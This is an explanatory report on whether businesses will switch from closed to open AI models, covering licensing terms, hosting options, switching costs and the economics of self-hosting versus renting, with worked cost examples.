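# Whether businesses will adopt open AI models: switching costs, support contracts and hosted services

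## Open and closed AI models, and how businesses buy them

Businesses use large language models, AI systems that respond to text with text, to answer customers, write software and search documents. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning that a business can use them only through the company that trained them or its licensed partners. Others are open, meaning that anyone may download and run them, and they often cost far less to use. But a lower price may not be enough to persuade a business to switch if it has already built its work around a closed model. It is also unclear how a company that gives its model away can pay to train the next one.

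### What a business pays for when it uses a model

Training a large language model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone with the file, a suitable computer and some freely available software can run the model. Open models have from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and the company that trains it, the developer, pays for this before it has sold anything. Running the trained model to produce answers, called inference, costs little per request, but every request adds to the cost.

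Sellers price inference by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. They charge one rate for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model produces. Suppose an insurer wants a draft reply to a customer's letter. Its software sends the letter, the relevant policy wording and some instructions, 3,000 tokens in all, and gets 500 tokens back. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI charged $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those rates the draft costs 1.1 cents. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, also closed, cost the same as Kimi, so an open model is not always cheaper.

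A cent or two per letter hardly matters unless there are millions of letters or the jobs get longer. A coding agent sends the model one request after another until the work is finished. In Amazon's (2026) tests of its own open model, Ergo, a software task cost $1.41 on average.

The software the insurer runs around the model is called a harness. It builds the prompt, lets the model use tools such as the claims database, and handles replies that break off halfway. The insurer may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the company's own data, perhaps several thousand past letters, so that the drafts follow house style. Both the harness and the fine-tuning are tailored to one model and may not suit its replacement.

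Some businesses put a gateway between the harness and the model. OpenRouter, the best known, gives customers access to hundreds of models from dozens of companies through a single connection, without having to set up each one separately. The payments company Stripe bought it in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion.

### Open weights and open source

Models called "open" come with quite different terms. Most are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights but not necessarily the training data or training code. The licence may also limit commercial use.

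Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. The software definition relies on source code as the form in which a programmer would choose to change a program, and when the Open Source Initiative began work, it was unclear what the equivalent was for an AI system. Under version 1.0 of the AI definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, it can provide a full description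 instead.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most used open models have a licence the organisation approves for software, but adds that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as "fully open" if it has an approved licence, so a model can be fully open to RedMonk and still not be open source under the Initiative's stricter definition.

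Several of the large 2026 releases have custom licences. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. The French company Mistral adapted the permissive MIT licence for its Large 4 model. Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that the model is free unless the user sells hosting of it.

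Access to a model's training data and code matters to a business that needs to audit how the model came to behave as it does, or to rebuild it, but a business that wants cheaper drafts of letters mostly needs permission to run the weights. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses the broad sense of "open" because published weights are enough to let people run a model without paying its developer, which puts pressure on the prices of all other models. Below, "open model" likewise covers both open-weight and open-source models.

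### Ways of buying a model

A business can adopt an open model without running it itself. It can rent one over the internet much as it rents a closed one, and the two differ mainly in who gets paid and who has to fix things when something breaks. The insurer's letter can take any of the following routes.

If the insurer buys a closed model directly from a developer such as Anthropic, the harness sends the 3,000 tokens to Anthropic's service, which runs Claude, returns the draft and bills for the tokens. Anthropic both trained the model and runs the service, so the insurer can call one company if the service goes down or a new version writes worse letters. The insurer could also buy Claude through a cloud company that partners with the developer, such as Google Cloud; OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Microsoft Azure. The insurer then pays the cloud company, which shares the income with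 the developer. The cloud company is responsible for the service, but only the developer can change the model. Nagle and Yue group these partners with the developer because they do not really compete with it.

With an open model, the insurer can go to a host, a company that runs open models on its own machines and charges others to use them. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it named Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius and Together AI among the companies already offering it. If the insurer picks Together AI, it sends both the letter and the payment there. The harness still sends text to an address and gets text back. Meta plays no part in the exchange, though it may collect payment from the host, depending on the licence. Mistral's terms for Large 4 seem designed to collect this kind of payment.

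The host is responsible for outages, slow replies and the safe handling of the letter. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a fault in the model itself, because Together AI did not train Muse Spark Open and Meta has no contract with the insurer. But an insurer that dislikes its host can move to another and keep the same model, while a customer of a closed model can switch only among the few hosts the developer has partnered with.

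Many developers of open models also sell access to them directly. In that case, the insurer sends its letter to Moonshot and pays Moonshot, which is responsible for both the model and the service, just as Anthropic is for Claude. When a model is first released, this may be the only way to get it. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days customers could get it only from Moonshot or with Moonshot's permission.

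If a developer publishes a model's weights, buyers can get the model elsewhere when the developer cannot serve them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *China Focus* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and other companies could then run K3 on their own machines.

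Amazon both develops AI models and sells cloud services. It rents out Ergo through Bedrock, its service for AI models, and customers can also download the weights and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). At those prices, the insurer's draft would cost less than half a cent.

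The last option is self-hosting, where the insurer runs an open model on machines it owns or rents. It would probably download the weights from Hugging Face, a site with more than 3 million models, which the chip company Nvidia bought in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. If the machines are in the insurer's own building, the letter never has to leave the premises. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open runs on just two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, although a busy claims department would need much more hardware.

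A business that hosts a model itself pays for hardware, electricity and staff to run it, rather than paying by the token. Whether this is cheaper depends largely on how heavily the business uses the hardware. The business is also responsible for dealing with failures. Common open-source licences provide the material "as is", without any warranty, so a business that wants round-the-clock support from an outside company has to buy it separately.

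A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another company to any of the ways of renting a model. The insurer pays OpenRouter, which pays the company that runs the model. If a draft fails to arrive, the fault may lie with a host that the insurer never chose.

### The leading open models in late 2026

The best open models are mostly Chinese. In mid-July 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led the models whose weights were already public, ahead of DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3, which are also Chinese. This ranking comes from Huxiu's *Kimi K3领衔开源突围* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had taken the lead.

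Western companies released several large open models that autumn. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Mistral followed on 29 October with Large 4, which it trained in its own European data centres. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but Cornelißen ranks it behind the best Chinese models, and it also trailed them in Amazon's tests. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and it replaced Meta's model as the leading American open model after less than seven weeks.

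Amazon's announcement gives scores for all these models on a public coding test, DeepSWE, and on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Both columns show the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Model | Developer | Type | Public test | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
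| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | open | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi beat all three closed models on the public test but finished about 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the private tasks. Amazon considers the private tasks more objective because it kept them out of Ergo's training data. But Amazon also chose those tasks, and its own model, Ergo, came first among the open models, so Ergo's lead over Kimi is somewhat suspect. The open models' gap to the closed ones is more credible because that result doesn't benefit Amazon.

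The gap can also be measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in data from January to about May 2026.

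The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A business with unusual or very long tasks should expect a lag towards the longer end of that range.

An open model that matches last summer's best models may be good enough for the insurer's letters. The insurer could rent one tomorrow from a hosting company without being locked in to that company. Many businesses in that position have still stayed with closed models, so the first thing to explain is what would make them switch.

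Their choice also affects developers. Anyone with the machines can sell access to an open model, subject to its licence, and competition among hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. The low price makes the model attractive to buyers but leaves little for the company that paid for the training. According to figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, open models account for 20% of use, measured in tokens, and 4% of revenue. A business that moves to an open model also relies on someone to train its successor, because otherwise a model that is three months behind today will soon be a year behind. Whether businesses will adopt open models is therefore tied to whether anyone can earn enough from free models to keep making them.

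## What it costs a business to change models

Before the insurer can send a letter drafted by a cheaper model, it has to adapt its prompts, test the results and get the new supplier approved. Economists use the term switching costs for what a buyer must spend or give up once to change supplier. Paul Klemperer, who developed much of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, distinguished the cost of closing one account and opening another, the cost of learning to use a new product, and costs that sellers create by contract, such as loyalty discounts. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer later traced switching costs to investments that a buyer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for the next. A business makes this kind of investment when it develops a prompt that works well only with Claude.

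A switching cost protects the current seller even when a rival's product is just as good. If moving costs the insurer $150,000, an open model that would save it $100,000 in total isn't worth adopting. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), citing Klemperer, describes the result as market power over locked-in customers, which sellers can use when setting prices.

### Rewriting prompts

A business's prompt can contain several pages of instructions, examples and formatting rules. Staff adjust it until the model's answers are right, and some of those adjustments suit only that model.

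*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well prompts tuned for one model work on another, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-5 solved 99.4% of the problems with the best prompt found for it. Meta's open Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.7% with that same prompt and 79.5% with the best prompt found for Llama. Reusing GPT-5's prompt therefore lowered Llama's score by about 11 points, and the rest of the gap between the two models came from Llama being weaker. In the other direction, GPT-5's score fell by only 2.4 points when it was given Llama's prompt.

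These figures are probably near the high end. The models are old, and the team had a reason to show a large problem because it was introducing a tool for adapting prompts. In one of its own tests, adapting the prompts made little difference. The test used a system of four agents that work together to retrieve examples, plan, write code and debug it. When all four moved from GPT-4o to Llama, the system solved 87.6% of the problems with the old prompts and 87.8% with adapted ones.

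Other experiments gave more mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others, in 49 pairings. Accuracy at chess puzzles rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for the open model DeepSeek-V3 usually beat the starting prompt on Llama and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and occasionally did worse. Both experiments set an easier test than PromptBridge did, because a prompt optimised for another model can beat a plain one and still fall well short of the best prompt for the new model.

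*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the closest experiment to ordinary business work. In it, a model had to extract details such as colour and screen size from 128,000 product listings. When the model was given only text, the unchanged old prompt scored about 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than an automatically adapted one on a 100-point measure of accuracy. The task description carried over well, but the instructions about output format didn't, and they sometimes produced records that other software couldn't read.

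Adapting a prompt by hand took about 60 person-days per model, and automation cut that to two days of oversight. At $1,000 a day, that saves about $58,000 per model. An adapted prompt may also cost more to run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the cost of a request from 5.1 to 16.2 cents but improved accuracy by only about half a point.

Verint, which sells software to call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, a small closed model that was about to be retired, in a question-answering service that handled 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested replacements. Verint rejected two open models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product needed. The open model Qwen3-32B had the same fault at first, but adding a few correctly formatted examples to the prompt fixed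 it. It then gave more correct answers than Haiku, by an estimated 9.8 points on Verint's own test questions, and cost less, so Verint chose it as the main replacement. The team also rewrote the prompt for another candidate, by hand and with two automatic tools, but got no clear improvement over the prompt written for Haiku.

The cost of moving a prompt to another model depends heavily on what the software does with the answer. A clerk who reads the insurer's draft letter can ignore a stray heading, but a program that expects XML may fail.

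### Replacing the harness and tool connections

Agents are harder to move because the harness has to handle many steps and recover from errors. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and two of the models in their developers' own harnesses as well. On a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 60% in a harness called PI. The open model GLM-5.3 completed 32% in PI and 43% in DeepSeek Harness. A business that used GPT in PI and changed only the model would see its completion rate fall by 29 points, 11 of them because it kept the old harness.

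The causes can be mundane. Kimi K3 sometimes tried to edit a file without supplying the new text. The harness OpenHands stops a run when the same action fails repeatedly, and it stopped 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. With another harness, openJiuwen, Kimi's score on the command-line tasks rose from 11% to 29%.

Results on office work give less reason for concern. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on tasks such as updating records and preparing reports. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. But picking a separate harness for each model, instead of one good harness for all, barely changed average scores and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. A business whose harness already works well with several models can probably keep it for this kind of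 work.

An agent also needs access to the company's systems. The insurer's agent may have permission to read claims but not to approve payments, and if the insurer changes models, it has to set up those limits again and test whether the new model works within them. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, counts credentials and access policies among the switching costs that protect the large American developers. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, reduces this work. Some of the work remains, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), because suppliers still differ in how their models call tools and how users log in.

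### Tests, data, staff and contracts

To find out whether a new model is good enough, a business needs a test suite, which is a collection of typical requests with a way to score the answers. Published average scores can't replace one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series 900 questions, 50 times each. Some upgrades raised the average score by as much as 7.3 points, yet the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. An insurer could therefore get worse answers on its hardest letters after an upgrade that raised the average score.

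A test suite is expensive to build, but a business can reuse most of it when it changes models. Verint used about 450 questions, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check the automatic scoring. The company can use those grades again the next time it changes models. Many software teams would have to build a test suite from scratch. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected thousands of code changes in which public software projects replaced a retired closed model, and only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a test suite.

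Kim's data also show roughly how the work grows with the complexity of the application. The median change added 6 lines of code if the software only sent prompts, 63 if it used tools or agents, 155 if it searched documents, and 693 if it used a fine-tuned model. The last figure is based on 62 cases. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the three more complex kinds all took between 224 and 411 lines. Lines of code are a poor measure of effort, since a six-line change may need weeks of testing.

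Fine-tuning is expensive to move to another model because the changes are in the old model's weights. The insurer can reuse its several thousand past letters as training data, but it has to pay for another round of training and test the result. If the old model is closed, the insurer also can't take the fine-tuned version with it, whereas a business that fine-tunes an open model can keep its version and run it with another host.

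Past conversations, saved preferences and searchable document collections may be hard to export if a business keeps them in a supplier's own memory service. An insurer that keeps its letters in its own database avoids most of this problem. The obstacle is shrinking for coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven systems, reports that suppliers now write tools to import work sessions saved in one another's products.

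Staff knowledge is harder to transfer to a new model. Employees learn where a model tends to go wrong and how to phrase requests to avoid those errors. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this experience as a source of lock-in in a mathematical model of competition between two developers. Each period of use makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer has more to lose by leaving. If the same experience also applies to a rival's model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer. The argument is theoretical, and it is unclear how much experience carries over in practice. The Verint prompt carried over well, which suggests that some of it does.

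A security review can rule out a model before anyone tests its answers. Verint checked candidates for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in every region where its customers' data had to stay, and many failed. An open model may also need a longer review than a closed one. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that the seller of a closed model has already done important safety work that the buyer of an open one must do. Falconer, an executive at the data company Confluent, gives no estimate of the cost. The insurer could avoid part of the review by renting the open model from a cloud company it has already approved.

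In a committed-spend contract, a customer promises to spend a certain sum over a year or more in return for a discount, and usually owes the money whether or not it uses the service. A customer with half a year left on such a contract therefore saves nothing by moving the work it covers to another supplier. If the commitment is to a cloud company that also rents out open models, the customer may be able to spend it on those instead.

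### When the saving outweighs the cost

A business gains by moving if the savings over the time it uses the new model exceed the switching cost:

share moved × monthly tokens × (closed price − open price − cost of lower quality) × months of use > switching cost

Suppose a firm uses four input tokens for every output token. In July 2026, according to Taboga, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, or $9 per million on average. GLM-5.2, then one of the leading open models, cost $1.40 and $4.40, or $2 on average. If the firm moves all its work and the answers are equally good, it saves $7 per million tokens.

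This example assumes that switching costs $150,000, or 150 person-days at $1,000 each. If prompt work took 60 days, as it did in Amazon's case, it would cost $60,000 and leave $90,000 for testing, connections and review. The table compares a firm that uses 100 million tokens a day, enough for about 29,000 of the insurer's letters, with one that uses 2 billion.

| | 100 million tokens a day | 2 billion tokens a day |
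|---|---|---|
| Daily cost, Claude Opus 4.8 | $900 | $18,000 |
| Daily cost, GLM-5.2 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Time to recover $150,000 | 214 days | 11 days |
| Daily cost, GLM-5.2 with 1.5 times the tokens | $300 | $6,000 |
| Time to recover $150,000 | 250 days | 12.5 days |

The smaller firm needs about seven months to break even, and the larger one needs less than two weeks. The larger firm may well have more applications to move and so a higher switching cost, but even if switching cost $1.5 million, it would break even in 107 days.

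The last two rows account for some models using more tokens to reach an answer. Using 50% more tokens adds about five weeks for the smaller firm. GLM-5.2 would have to use 4.5 times as many tokens as Opus to eliminate the saving, which seems unlikely. Taboga reports that running one large collection of tests cost $3,753 with Opus 4.8 and $712 with GLM-5.2. That is about the ratio to expect from their list prices if both used similar numbers of tokens. Kimi K3, however, lost part of its price advantage by using more tokens. It cost 40% to 50% less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but only 29% less for the whole set of tests.

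Lower quality can add far more to a business's costs than extra tokens. At the July prices, one of the insurer's drafts costs 2.75 cents with Opus and 0.64 cents with GLM, a saving of 2.1 cents. If a clerk needs five minutes, worth $2.50, to repair a bad draft, then one more bad draft in every hundred from the cheaper model adds 2.5 cents per letter, which is more than the saving. Labour costs can easily outweigh token prices when people check and correct the work, and mistakes may cost even more when nobody checks it.

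List prices may also exaggerate the saving. An agent resends much of the same text with each request, and sellers commonly charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Across the harnesses that Li and colleagues tested, 49% to 99% of input came from storage. A firm should therefore apply the rule using the average price on its own bill.

The main risk for the smaller firm is how long it takes to recover the switching cost. If it moved in mid-July 2026, it would have saved $70,000 by late October, after 100 days, which is less than half the switching cost. By then Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5, a better model than Opus 4.8, for about $7.20 per million tokens on the same mix, twice the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Compared with upgrading to Opus 5.5, staying on GLM-5.2 would now save the firm $520 a day instead of $700 and leave it with an older model. It would need another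 five months to break even. If it went back to Anthropic at that point in October for the better model, it would lose $80,000 plus the cost of returning. The larger firm would already be $1.25 million ahead after the same 100 days and could afford to move again.

A firm that expects to use a model for only four months has to use about 180 million tokens a day to recover $150,000 at the July prices. If it uses fewer, it has to switch more cheaply or keep the model longer.

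Staying with a closed model also costs money, because developers retire old versions. Kim cites trackers showing that the typical life of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI at least six months for its generally available models. A business then has to test a replacement. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1, which *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes, that prompts written for other models might need changes. If that work would have cost the smaller firm $50,000, moving to GLM-5.2 costs only $100,000 more than staying, and the firm breaks even in 143 days instead of 214.

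Only 8% of the projects in Kim's data that named a new model moved to a different company, even though a retirement should be a good time to change supplier. Most of the rest stayed with the developer that had retired their old model. Kim's sample consists of public software projects, many of them small, so large businesses may behave differently. For a simple application, switching to the designated successor may require little more than changing the model name. An advantage of open models is that nobody can withdraw weights a business has already downloaded, although a host may stop offering them.

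### Making it cheaper to switch

Many hosts accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a business with a simple application can switch by changing only the web address, access key and model name in its code. If it uses a gateway such as OpenRouter, it only has to change the model name.

Neither solves the problem of models behaving differently. Li and colleagues reached all five of their models through OpenRouter, and the scores still depended heavily on the harness. Only 3% of the changes that Kim examined were in software that already used a gateway or a similar layer. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the change smaller, but the figures don't clearly support this. The median change added 20 lines with an existing layer and 8 without one. Simple applications probably need few changes and rarely have a gateway, which would explain the difference. Adding the layer during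 the move took 164 lines.

Automation could save more where prompt work makes up much of the switching cost. If the firm in the example could cut its prompt work from 60 days to two, as Amazon did, its switching cost would fall to $92,000 and the smaller firm would break even in about four months. Coding agents can also make many of the software changes. In Kim's sample, 43% of the code changes listed an AI assistant as a co-author.

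A business can also move only the tasks that are easy to move. Suppose 60% of the smaller firm's tokens go on routine letters, and moving those takes only $30,000 of work because they need no tools or strict format. The firm saves $420 a day, so it recovers the $30,000 in 71 days. It can keep the closed model for complicated claims and decide about those later. Falconer likewise recommends open models for narrow jobs such as sorting documents or detecting personal data.

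Software can choose a model for each request. In one approach, called a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the answer looks poor. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites research in which this cut costs by up to 98% with no loss of quality, though savings that large depend on most requests being easy. It also cites a survey in which 11% of business teams had changed supplier within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. It concludes that businesses more often add a supplier than replace one. Using two suppliers adds back some of the cost, because the business has to maintain two sets of prompts and test two models.

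### Exit charges and the law

Cloud companies have often charged customers to move their data out. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits charges for switching between cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. As adopted, it allows a provider to charge a departing customer no more than the provider's own costs of the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. The provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move.

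The Act's switching rules do not mention AI models by name. A model rented over the internet appears to fit the Act's broad definition of a cloud service, but that reading is open to dispute. If that reading is correct, the insurer could take out the data it put in and the data its use generated, such as past conversations. It probably could not demand the weights of a fine-tuned closed model, because the Act protects the provider's intellectual property.

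The UK's Competition and Markets Authority completed an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that data transfer charges and technical barriers made it harder to switch cloud providers, but it did not ban the charges. The inquiry group recommended that the authority consider using its powers under a 2024 law to set special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Because the inquiry dealt with cloud infrastructure, such rules might apply to models that businesses rent through those two companies, but not to models they buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

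Data-transfer charges are small for text. At 100 million tokens a day, a year of text takes up about 150 gigabytes, and the smaller firm would pay $15 to move it at an illustrative 10 cents per gigabyte. Breaking a committed-spend contract could cost the same firm tens of thousands of dollars, and the Data Act does not count early-termination penalties as switching charges.

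## What an open model costs to run

After the one-time cost of moving, a business pays for every answer its new model produces, whether it rents the model from a host or runs the free weights itself. Taboga concludes that only a small share of AI customers can use published weights directly, because running them takes machines, machine-learning staff, and ways to test and monitor the model.

### The cost of a server

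The machines that run a model have to hold all of it in memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices. At one byte per weight, a common compressed format, K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes. It uses only 104 billion weights for each token, which saves computing but not memory, because it may use different weights for the next token.

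Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran models on Nvidia H100 processors with 96 gigabytes of memory, which each cost $6.98 an hour to rent from Microsoft's cloud. K3 would need 30 of them, at a cost of about $5,000 a day however little it was used. The smaller firm in the earlier example, which uses 100 million tokens a day, could buy them from Moonshot for $540 a day at K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Heavier compression might halve the number of processors, but K3 would still be far too big for that firm to run.

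For a model that fits on one server, the cost depends on how much work the server does:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time busy)

"Tokens per second" is the server's maximum output rate, and "share of time busy" is its actual output rate divided by that maximum.

Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running models, gives the example of a $500,000 server that lasts four years, which is about $10,400 a month, or $14 an hour. If electricity, cooling and networking bring the total to $20 an hour, and the server can produce 5,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $1.11 when it is always busy and $5.56 when it is busy a fifth of the time. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis put the median price of large open models at $2.10 per million output tokens, so this server would be cheaper only if it were busy more than 53%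 of the time. The comparison is rough, because sellers also charge for input and reading input takes up some of the server's time.

Studies cited by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found that large computing clusters were commonly less than 60% busy and sometimes less than 50%.

Patil measured the effect of idle time by sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on one H100. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output.

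| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

A processor can work on many requests at once, so its output rises with traffic while the rent stays the same. Even the top row is a lot of traffic for one business. A request every second adds up to 66 million tokens a day, while the smaller firm's 29,000 letters a day come to about one every three seconds. Microsoft rents these processors in pairs. Patil's figures assume someone else pays for the second one, so a firm with no use for it would pay twice as much as the figures show.

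Sending the processor more than 50 requests a second makes customers wait longer and saves the firm almost nothing. If the firm promises that 99% of answers will start within 0.3 seconds and then arrive at a steady pace, it can send this processor at most about 25 requests a second, and its cost per token is 18% above the minimum. Across the six combinations of model and compression that Patil tested, keeping that promise added between 13% and 91% to the minimum cost per token.

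Making a server faster does not lower the cost per token unless the firm has more work for it. Red Hat describes a system that can process 1.44 billion tokens a day but receives only 500 million. If engineers raise its capacity to 1.8 billion, it is idle for more of the day and each token costs the same.

The firm also needs people to look after the server. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) puts the engineering time behind a "free" model at about $6,000 a month. The $20-an-hour server costs $14,600 a month, so adding the engineering time raises the break-even point from 53% to 75% of capacity. If the firm also wants a second server in case the first one fails, the pair can safely carry only one server's worth of work. A million tokens then cost at least $2.68, more than the $2.10 median price. A company with ten busy servers could share one spare among them. If the same $6,000 of engineering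 time were enough for all eleven, a million tokens could cost as little as $1.27.

### Why a host is usually cheaper

A host has the same kinds of costs as a firm that runs its own server, but it can keep its machines busier because it serves many customers. Suppose one customer's demand averages 100 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 100, and it wants enough capacity for two standard deviations above the average. It needs capacity for 300 requests a minute and uses a third of that on average. If 100 such customers share a host and their demand varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is only 10% of the average. With the same margin of two standard deviations, the host needs capacity 20% above average demand and uses 83% of it. On the $20 server, a customer running alone would pay $3.33 per million tokens and the host would pay $1.33.

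Real customers do not use models at independent times, since most of them work office hours. Hosts can partly offset this by serving several continents and selling idle time at a discount. Doubleword, a host, charges half its normal price for Kimi K3 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. Hosts also work on a scale that few customers could match. Fireworks AI alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. That is 20,000 times the volume of the larger firm in the earlier example.

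An owner cannot save much by switching off idle machines, because most of the money is already spent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that $240,000 of hardware with older processors could run Kimi K2, a large model that preceded K3, at 800 tokens a second. In constant use for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, it would produce 507 million tokens a month. Spread over four years, the hardware alone would cost $9.86 per million tokens, or $2.38 if it ran around the clock. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, a later model of the same size, so a firm that used its machines only in office hours would have spent less by buying from Moonshot.

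Buying tokens from a hosted service is clearly cheaper for the smaller firm. Running the $20-an-hour server would cost it $480 a day, before paying any engineers. It could buy its 100 million tokens for about $84 at the median prices for large open models, which are $0.53 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens.

The larger firm, with 2 billion tokens a day, would pay about $1,690 a day at those prices. If two servers could handle its busiest hours, the firm would pay $1,160 a day, including engineering time, and save about $530. If it needed four, it would pay $2,120, about $430 more. A firm of this size should test the model with its own traffic before buying anything.

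### When self-hosting makes sense

High volume is the usual argument for self-hosting. A second article, tianpan.co (2026), puts the threshold at about 100 million tokens a day of steady, predictable traffic. That is plausible if the alternative is an expensive closed model, but far too low if the firm can rent an open model from a host. The smaller firm would spend $900 a day on Claude Opus 4.8 and about $680 a day on the $20 server and its engineers, but much less than either on a hosted open model.

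Whether self-hosting is worth the money depends as much on how steady a firm's use is as on its volume. Patil, in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, compares self-hosting to renting a car, which makes sense for a two-week road trip but not for one trip to the shops. A firm can use some of its server's quiet hours for non-urgent work, such as sorting old documents overnight.

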